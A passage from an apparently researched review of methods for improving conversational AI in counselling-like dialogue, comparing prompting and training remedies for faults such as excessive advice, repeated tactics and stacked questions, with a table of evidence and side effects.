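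The persistence results depend heavily on the judge. Three people with counselling training barely agreed about persistence (their agreement score was 0.13, where 1 is perfect), partly because one of them counted pushiness as persistence. But their majority view matched the judge's preference in 76 per cent of the comparisons they could decide.

### Comparing the measures

| Measure | Failure it addresses | Evidence | Side effect |
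|---|---|---|---|
| Detailed instructions | Advice, shallow listening | Ten models on fixed transcripts, with no simple prompt for comparison | Long replies that interpret too much |
| List of past tactics | Repeated tactics | Two small models on fixed transcripts | One model talked about itself more |
| Expert questions and advice | Missing questions | 21 people over 10 days | Experts' time, and few follow-ups beyond the list |
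| Second model as supervisor | Directive replies | Five models with simulated clients, plus 60 professional raters | Half as many questions from GPT-6 Sol, slower replies |
| MINT | Repeated tactics, too much advice | Two small models on fixed transcripts | Replies more than twice as long |
| Note2Chat | Missed facts, stopping too early | One small model with 500 simulated patients | No penalty for stacked questions |
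| Preference training against arguing | Confrontation | Three small models on fixed transcripts | Less persistence |

When researchers compared prompting directly with training, prompting often corrected the targeted fault at least as well. Listing past tactics in the prompt reduced repetition slightly more than training with MINT did. GPT-4o followed the therapy scripts more closely when they were in its prompt than after fine-tuning, and a written instruction improved Qwen3-8B's attunement more than preference training did. Training seems most useful for teaching a small model which facts to pursue, but Zhou and colleagues didn't test whether a detailed prompt could do the same for a large model.

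Most of these tests used small models or simulated patients. Only Sun and colleagues had people talk to the finished system, and those people were trying to walk more, not seeking a diagnosis. None of the studies tested a remedy for asking several questions at once. A developer's best option for that problem is still to instruct the model to ask one question at a time, which ChatGPT did imperfectly in 2023.
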